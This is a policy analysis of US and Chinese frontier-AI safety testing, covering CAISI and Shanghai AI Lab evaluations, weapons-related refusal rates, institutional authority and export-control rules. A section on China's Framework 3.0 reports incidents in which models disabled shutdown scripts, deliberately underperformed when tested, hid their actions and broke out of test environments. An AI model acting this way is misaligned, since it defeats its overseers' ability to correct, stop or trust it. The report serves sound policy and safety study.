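DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's results differ mostly because of the tests each chose. On well-known science and mathematics benchmarks, CAISI also found V4 within a few points of GPT-5.5. The large gaps were in rewriting software in a different programming language (44 percent for V4 against 78 for GPT-5.5), abstract puzzles (46 against 79) and hacking challenges (32 against 71, though V4's score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks).

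The software test and the puzzle set were not public, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on them, which makes them better evidence of how well V4 can solve unfamiliar problems. But DeepSeek also cannot check the questions. CAISI had at least committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the scores.

The Kimi K3 test was narrower because of the model's hosting set-up. UK AISI and CAISI estimated the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark. They also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so Kimi K3's one success is stronger evidence of a threat to small, badly protected companies than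 to a bank.

AISI has also found that open-weight models narrowed their gap with closed models in hacking this year, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

### Shanghai AI Lab's tests of American models

China's closest counterpart to this work is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. It covers 18 models. Nine are American: four of Meta's Llama models, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one from Google. Eight are Chinese and one is French.

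The researchers tested for seven kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people's opinions, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. For all but collusion, they sorted models into green, yellow, and red zones. A developer could release a green model with routine monitoring, would need stronger protections for a yellow one, and should suspend work on a red one.

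Shanghai AI Lab put no model in the red zone, and none in the yellow zone for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. It put most models in the yellow zone for manipulation. In biology and chemistry, the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models, partly because some models beat human experts at finding mistakes planted in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1 percent on that test and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for the experts. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored only 20.9 percent, but it beat every American model on a different test of laboratory troubleshooting.

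The Chinese laboratory's researchers tested the closed American models through their developers' APIs. They ran most open models on their own hardware, but used APIs for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama. The American agency downloaded DeepSeek's models instead, at least in its 2026 tests.

The new edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) tested 13 models, five of them American: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Google's open-weight Gemma 3. It updated five risk areas, but not biology and chemistry, and put more effort into fixes. It found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects when as little as 1 to 5 percent of its training data was bad. It also found that telling an agent to behave safely gave only superficial protection against its picking up bad habits as it worked.

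The Shanghai researchers recognize that any developer could have these problems. They compare models by size, openness and reasoning ability, and show little interest in which country is ahead. That question usually comes first in the American evaluations.

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* addresses cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled.

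### Requests for help with weapons

American and Chinese testers come closest to agreeing on how readily models refuse requests about biological weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, report that an independent evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused such requests less reliably than American models. They give no figures, and their claim that China's open models are riskier in general goes well beyond this one result.

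CAISI found much the same with GLM-5.2. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. The agency scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so the results don't show whether the answers would have worked.

In the hacking tests, GLM-5.2's willingness to help depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building working attacks on software without the malicious framing.

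Chinese testing on biology found a similar pattern. Shanghai AI Lab gave each model 600 requests about biological hazards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, refused 95.6 percent of them and o4-mini refused 74.8 percent, compared with 50.4 percent for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 12.8 percent for DeepSeek V3. The lab accessed all four models through APIs, so the gap cannot be explained simply by comparing a closed service with a downloaded model that has no added safeguards.

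However, some American models also did badly in the same study. On a set of openly harmful chemistry questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4.2 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.4 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for R1-0528. The evidence supports criticism of particular models on particular tests, but only weakly supports a general rule about Chinese and American models.

### One model, two sets of scores

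DeepSeek R1-0528 is the clearest example of a model that both sides have tested. CAISI published the model's scores next to those of Kimi K2 Thinking, and three of the benchmarks match ones used in Shanghai.

| Benchmark | Shanghai AI Lab | CAISI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 25.0 | 35.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 69.7 | 81.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional and academic knowledge) | 83.6 | 89.0 |

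The American agency gave the Chinese model a higher score than Shanghai AI Lab did every time, which counts against the idea that the agency marks Chinese models down. A difference in test set-up is a more likely explanation. On Cybench, Shanghai AI Lab let each model try each of the 40 tasks once, with at most 30 messages. The gap there is about four tasks, and chance could explain some of it. On GPQA Diamond, the gap is about 23 questions out of 198, which is too large to be chance. The laboratory gave R1-0528 the same score, 69.7, as DeepSeek V3, a model without R1's extra reasoning, so something in the laboratory's procedure may have lowered R1-0528's score.

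The two sides both run agent tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AISI, and have used the same basic agent design. This makes a joint test easier to set up, but it hasn't made their scores comparable.

The differences also affect safety judgements. In Shanghai AI Lab's scheme, a model sets off an early warning for cyberattacks once it solves more than 40 percent of Cybench. No model in its study came close. In CAISI's results, GPT-5, Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss all passed that mark. These are not the models tested in Shanghai, but a difference in procedure that shifts a score by ten points could decide whether a model sets off the warning.

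A model's ranking also depends on which models it is compared with. R1-0528 had the highest Cybench score in the Shanghai study, slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. It trailed in the American study, which compared it with Opus 4, a stronger model than Sonnet 4, and GPT-5, which came out after the Shanghai tests ended.

Even the American figures vary. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, a test of building software attacks. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI put it at 24 percent. The difference wouldn't change anyone's view of GLM-5.2, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of two or three points.

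### Safety findings and political argument

Chinese readers could easily take the first American evaluation as political. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the agency to study competition and the adoption of foreign AI as well as security.

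The hijacking results appeared alongside download figures, prices and a test of political content. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported the finding that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Buyers may well want to know how often a model does this, but it has no bearing on whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

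The developers counter mainly with their own test results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. Dong's objection that American institutions set the standards has some force here, because Z.ai cannot inspect that test. The World Internet Conference group, which included several Chinese developers, asked in November for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", but a score on a private benchmark is hard for outsiders to review.

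CAISI's results don't look slanted toward American models. It reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing a 2025 finding that had favored the American side. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on it.

The complaint is strongest on safeguards. In its GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' filters on and the Chinese models with no added filters. That comparison is fair for a company that plans to run GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's own service, where CAISI warns that tests could give different results. All the American models CAISI lists for this comparison were closed. Adding an American open-weight model, as CAISI did in 2025, would help separate the effect of nationality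 from that of openness.

Graders outside both governments have not found a neat national divide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. Three Z.ai staff members contributed to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project with Concordia AI that came out four months after the American assessment. The timing alone doesn't show that the assessment led to the framework.

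### What one-sided tests miss

These tests nearly always come too late to affect a release. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. GLM-5.2 had been available for about three weeks when its assessment came out.

Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service on 16 July and planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were out, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. Moonshot then released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Without an agreement, it had no duty to delay the release or respond to the findings.

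Outside testers also can't see models that a developer keeps to itself. A company can use a powerful model internally for months, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that such a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They call assessments based on public products and information "valuable but insufficient". Testers don't learn how the company trained the model, what the company's own tests found or whether it left out bad results. An accurate finding may also become misleading within weeks if the developer changes the model or its filters.

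Both routes could also become more restricted. Some Chinese models are already closed. Liu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao as proprietary. Chinese draft limits on exporting weights could prevent Americans from obtaining more Chinese models. The September US advisory on distillation makes an ordinary paid account a less reliable way for Chinese laboratories to test closed models.

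## Finding institutions with the skill and the authority to test

Anyone can test a published model, but testing one jointly or before its release requires officials on each side who can agree to the test and specialists who can run it. In both Washington and Beijing, these officials and specialists mostly work in different institutions, and the best testers usually can't commit their government to anything.

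### CAISI and its limits

CAISI, which tested the DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot models, is the obvious candidate on the American side. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then remade it as what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about it use the name CAISI.

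According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also meant to help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards, so a Chinese official might reasonably doubt that CAISI wanted a neutral method for a joint test.

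CAISI's testers have plenty of experience. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that they had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just signed agreements, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some of the work can be done in classified settings.

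CAISI does all this with very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small. A bill in Congress would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that the specialists CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector.

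CAISI also lacks a permanent head. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The director of NIST is now filling in. Two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that politics will shape the findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring CAISI more money and influence. In a joint test with China, closer ties to the White House could let CAISI promise more, but could also give Beijing less reason to regard its results as independent.

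Another problem is whether CAISI can publish its findings. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing them (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). CAISI still published its evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any order at that point didn't stop it from publishing work on Chinese models. By November, though, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing research. China could hardly rely on a partner that might not be free to release its half of the results.

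### Who decides in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the central decision to a different agency, the NSA. Under the order, national-security agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which get early access. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

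Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published it on 10 September. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it. Companies should submit nearly finished models, and officials from several agencies share the review.

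In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. A foreign partner might also find them easier to deal with than an intelligence agency, although their Pentagon contracts would worry Beijing.

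The Energy Department also has testers. Since April 2024, its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to assess what help they might give with nuclear and radiological weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes them as the only parts of the US government that have regularly run classified evaluations of frontier models.

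People above the testers settle serious disputes over models. This year the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models.

### The White House Accord

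In September, the White House turned to the companies themselves. On the 29th, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks;
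- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

The auditors matter most for cross-border testing, because they could become a new group with access to unreleased models. But their main task is to find out whether a company's controls work, which might include running a biological test on the model or only checking that the company ran one. The signatories have not agreed on a common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two auditors could approve two companies on different evidence.

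The companies have until 31 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum standards for internal controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called the Accord morally binding but that it creates no legal duty. A company that disliked an auditor's questions could limit the auditor's access or hire a different auditor. Some state laws go further by requiring safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits.

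### China's regulators and laboratories

China's most important AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content, data security and algorithms. But according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Ministry of Science and Technology led work on China's 2017 national AI plan, and the CAC had only a marginal role. The science ministry still has a say over research. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the Ministry of Commerce controls exports and takes part in the trade talks that now include AI.

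TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, writes guidance and standards but doesn't license models. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions, though from abroad it looks like CAISI's counterpart. The Asia Society stresses that the network itself does no testing, although several members do.

One of those members is Shanghai AI Laboratory, where Liu and colleagues have already tested both American and Chinese models. Its staff would be a strong choice to run a joint test. Another possible partner is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance under Zeng Yi, who led the World Internet Conference project on joint evaluation.

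The Chinese testers seem to lack official access. The Asia Society found no sign that they work as closely with Chinese developers as CAISI does with American ones, or that they have comparable links to biosecurity and police bodies that would let them test models in classified settings. This judgement is based on public evidence, and any secret testing in China would be hard to detect from abroad.

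### Assessment and filing under the Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, bind any company that offers a chatbot or other generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Before launch, the company may have to complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Regulators can also inspect the training data, how workers labelled it, and the algorithms, as the analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label what the AI produces.

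The CAC thus has a power that no American tester has. Its filing system is the main clearance for generative AI services, and Chinese companies held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But clearance does not necessarily mean that officials have checked whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Much of the system deals with data and content, and the Asia Society concludes that China still has no body with clear authority to judge frontier risks.

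The Measures also leave a gap that is very important for Chinese developers. Zhao says that merely releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A company could therefore need to file its chatbot even though anyone could already download the model behind it.

### What Framework 3.0 adds

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, working with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The framework covers many dangers that the Interim Measures were not written for, but only as guidance.

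TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and asks whether people will be able to predict and control where this leads. It also warns that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions nobody gave it, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

The drafters base these warnings on reported incidents. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user told them to stop. Others noticed that they were being tested and deliberately did worse or hid what they had done. Some also broke out of a test environment to get a better score and attacked real systems. The drafters recognise that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable, which is a problem for both the CAC's assessments and CAISI's tests.

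Earlier versions of the framework treated loss of control mainly as a future possibility. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about it in China's plans for AI standards. Version 3.0 treats loss of control as something closer to what testers could check now. According to Zhao, it also calls on developers to verify safety during training, which is earlier than a filing just before launch.

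Some of this guidance may become binding. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* describes a path from the framework to national standards, then to rules for each industry and to companies' own procedures. The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents. If the draft standard includes tests for deception or escape, Chinese regulators would have a firm reason to ask for them.

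### The rules side by side

The two countries' rules differ on what triggers a test, who performs it, when it happens and whether anyone can stop the release:

| | US: June 2026 order | US: White House Accord | China: Interim Measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a check? | A developer volunteers a model with strong hacking ability | A company's own promise covering its frontier models | A company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China |
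| Who performs it? | Officials from several agencies | Company staff and an outside auditor | The CAC requires an assessment and works with technical bodies |
| At what stage? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | During training and use | Mainly before public launch, with some duties during training and after launch |
| Can the government block release? | No | No | In practice yes for a public service; doubtful for downloadable weights |

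Under the American arrangements, testers can examine a model earlier and study its dangerous abilities more closely, but only if the developer agrees. China's rules are compulsory and include a clear point at which officials can refuse approval, but a company that used a powerful model only internally would probably not reach that point. Neither country guarantees that an independent specialist will test every dangerous model before its release.

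### The expertise-authority gap

In both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models often have little power over developers, and the people with power often can't evaluate the models. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", and its analysts think it could delay cooperation even when both presidents want it. They point to the Geneva meeting of 2024, which had no technical agency behind it.

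Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University uses the same phrase in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), which places most of the knowledge in companies, universities and specialist safety groups, and the authority in government. This version of the gap is harder to close by reorganising ministries, since governments would have to hire the experts or find regular ways to consult them.

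The description fits CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab well. It fits the NSA less well, because the agency has technical skill and its director can decide which models count as covered. But that authority applies only to hacking ability and does not include stopping a release. The NNSA similarly has both skill and official standing in nuclear matters. So some US institutions combine skill with some authority, each for one kind of danger, but they are among the least likely to admit Chinese visitors.

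Trump's new Super Intelligence Force doesn't obviously help. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Together they have plenty of authority, but none runs CAISI. Their report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the beginning of February.

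### One request, two bureaucracies

Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab want to know whether an open-weight model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. They would agree on a set of questions, and each would test its own copy of the model on them. Neither government has published a procedure for this, so we have to infer one from what each office does.

In Washington, the request would probably start at the Treasury, because Bessent leads the AI dialogue. His staff is small and does not usually work on AI. The State Department would want to approve the diplomatic side. The Commerce Department would then have to let CAISI take part. This should be the easy step, because biosecurity is already in CAISI's mandate. Because CAISI's leaders now report informally to the White House, an official there would probably have to approve as well.

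Officials then have to clear the questions. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so if a question drew on secret knowledge about biological weapons, the agency that held the secret would have to release the information or have the question removed. Commerce's export-control officials would also need to decide whether CAISI could share the questions and its elicitation methods without a licence. The NSA director's designation wouldn't be necessary, because the June order is about hacking, though the NSA might still ask to be consulted. That makes six approvals, from Treasury, State, Commerce, the White House, the agency responsible for any secrets and the export-control office.

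In Beijing, the request would reach Vice-Premier He Lifeng's trade team and the Commerce Ministry. The Foreign Ministry would examine it as a matter of international AI policy. The CAC, the main regulator of generative AI, would need to agree. The science and industry ministries could each claim a say over a research laboratory working on test standards. The security ministries would want to know what the questions revealed about Chinese biology, and officials would have to clear any data or technology leaving the country. CnAISDA could bring the right scientists together, but it couldn't grant any of these approvals.

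Different leaders also oversee these Chinese offices. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the cyberspace system, Ding Xuexiang science and technology, Zhang Guoqing industry, and He Lifeng trade with the United States. If they disagreed, the request might have to go to Xi, who is unlikely to want to decide something as detailed as whether to use a virology questionnaire.

Testing an unreleased model would be harder, because the developer would have to consent too. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, so an American company could refuse to let Chinese testers take part even if every office in Washington had approved.

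### Whether different rules prevent cooperation

Most of the differences in the table wouldn't stop a joint test. Two laboratories can run the same questions on the same model even if one country regulates public services and the other relies on promises, and even if the CAC and the NSA define a frontier model differently.

Using the results is harder. The open-weight models that are easiest to test together appear to fall outside the American review, and releasing their weights may not trigger China's filing rules. If the virus test found something alarming, regulators in both countries might have no pending decision that the result could change. A finding about a closed model would have a more obvious use, but access is much harder to get.

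Secrecy is a barrier, though. If the test and its threshold are classified, American officials can't fully explain how they judge a model's hacking ability, and they can't teach Chinese counterparts a framework that they won't show their own public. For Bessent's exchange of "best practices" to make much progress, Washington would have to declassify some of this material or choose a subject other than cyber risks.

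The two sides may also disagree about what belongs on the agenda. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews sees this as part of a wider difference, in which Americans worry about technology escaping human control while Chinese officials also worry about it disrupting the state and social order. The two sides could leave export controls for another meeting and still test for biological risks.

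The Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to concentrate its testing in a few CnAISDA members with real authority. Until then, Xiao's proposal for a joint technical working group looks more practical. The group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods and what each side expects developers to do before release. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could send people. If they discussed only published methods, they could start without most of the approvals that the virus test would need.

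## Getting through export controls and data laws

A working group that compares published methods should have no trouble with export law in either country, but it will run into legal problems when it wants to run tests. Both governments changed the relevant rules in 2026, apparently without considering safety testing.

### What counts as an export

The main American export rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. They cover goods, software and technical knowledge. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), explains the three basic acts they regulate. An export takes an item from the United States to another country, a re-export takes it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within one foreign country. Sending a file can also be an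 export.

If an American engineer shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese visitor in Virginia, the law treats this as an export to China, even though nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. The rule is based on the visitor's citizenship or permanent residence, so working for a university in Switzerland would make no difference.

Many exports need no licence. Whether one is required depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The regulations also exclude published technology, so two laboratories can run the same public benchmark on the same downloaded model without asking BIS.

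### The June order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter ordering Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. BIS calls this an "is-informed" letter, because it informs one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules don't list.

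The law firm Mayer Brown writes in an analysis on Mondaq that a US company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. With it, users could get the models to find unknown security holes and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Mayer Brown thought the order was new in treating access to a model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export, as long as the foreigners received no technology or source code. API access looks much the same, since the user gets answers but no copy of the model. Congress is considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that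 BIS does not already have it.

The department had also never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It relied partly on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule against items reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That rule might justify keeping a model from certain Chinese users, but it's a strange basis for requiring a licence for an office worker in Canada. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with Canadian employees, sued to overturn the order.

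Lutnick partly eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Commerce then withdrew the controls altogether. A trade bulletin from the Shenzhen city government listed the withdrawal on 6 July, so the controls lasted less than four weeks.

Withdrawing the order did not settle whether BIS has this power. A Chinese tester with API access probably needs no American licence today, but Commerce could send another letter in the middle of a test. If the new letter repeated the wording of the withdrawn order, British testers would lose access too.

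### The November rule on remote chips

American rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips abroad and use them remotely. A BIS rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury also leads the AI dialogue with China, so the officials who would have to request an exemption for joint testing work for a department that helped write the rule.

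The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. It also covers chips already installed if their use changes. The rule applies worldwide, and AnJie Broad reads it as covering data centres outside the United States.

A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, you multiply the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100, one of the chips that the rule covers, does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

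- one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP
- the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- a test site with 64 chips: 64 × 15,800 ≈ 1 million TPP

A 64-chip site would use about a twelfth of the allowance and still be big enough to test very large models. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the site would have about 5,100 gigabytes in total. A model with two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 4,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and less if the testers compress it.

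The site's location could cause more difficulty than its size. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, and AnJie Broad says this applies to any quantity. National Law Review (2026) notes an exclusion for end users with headquarters in the United States, if the supplier reports the shipments every month. An American company running a test centre in Singapore could use that exclusion, but an international institute probably couldn't.

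How to count towards the 12 million is also unclear. AnJie Broad thinks the text doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to all of them together, a commercial data centre already supplying 11.5 million TPP to Chinese companies would exceed the limit by adding our 64 chips. Data centres that share work over a network may also count as one. The testers would be safer with a separate building and no connection to anyone else's machines.

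### Does the chip rule cover a state institute?

The law firms describe the restricted customers differently. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to access for "companies headquartered in" China and some other places, or companies whose ultimate parent is there. A state institute such as Shanghai AI Laboratory may not count as a company in this sense. But Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) refers to "entities" located in China or under Chinese control, which would clearly include a state institute.

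If "companies" is meant literally, Shanghai AI Lab might be able to use any amount of computing power abroad without triggering this part of the rule. BIS probably didn't intend that, so a careful host would assume that the lab counts as a company. Even if it doesn't, testing a Chinese company's model might still provide computing power "to or for" that company.

For a 64-chip site, the question matters only if the host already has other Chinese customers. It would matter more for a permanent test centre with a thousand chips. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so either government could ask it for an answer before building anything.

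AnJie Broad explains that the chip rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on the nationality of its staff. A Chinese scientist employed by a Swiss institute could use the chips without bringing the institute under the rule. But showing her controlled American technology could still be an export to China, because the deemed export rules do depend on nationality.

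In the same rule, BIS deleted the export licensing category for the weights of powerful closed models, a control that would have mattered a great deal to testers. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. Export rules about particular users and uses still apply to closed American weights.

### Chinese institutions on the Entity List

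One of those rules is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American items. For most listed Chinese organisations, the requirement covers everything under the export regulations, including items that other Chinese buyers can receive without one. The Commerce Department added Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research institute, in March 2025.

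A listing doesn't stop Americans from testing a published model, as CAISI did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But CAISI would have to deal with the licence requirement before sending Z.ai its unpublished test software so that the company could reproduce a worrying result.

The list can also change during a project. In June 2026, Commerce put off adding more than a hundred Chinese companies, according to another issue of the Shenzhen trade bulletin. A Chinese partner might be unlisted when it signs the agreement but on the list by the time of the test.

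### China's Announcement 48

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry proposed their own controls on AI models on 16 October 2026. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), usually called Announcement 48, would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies would need a licence to export restricted technologies and could not export prohibited ones at all.

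A model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

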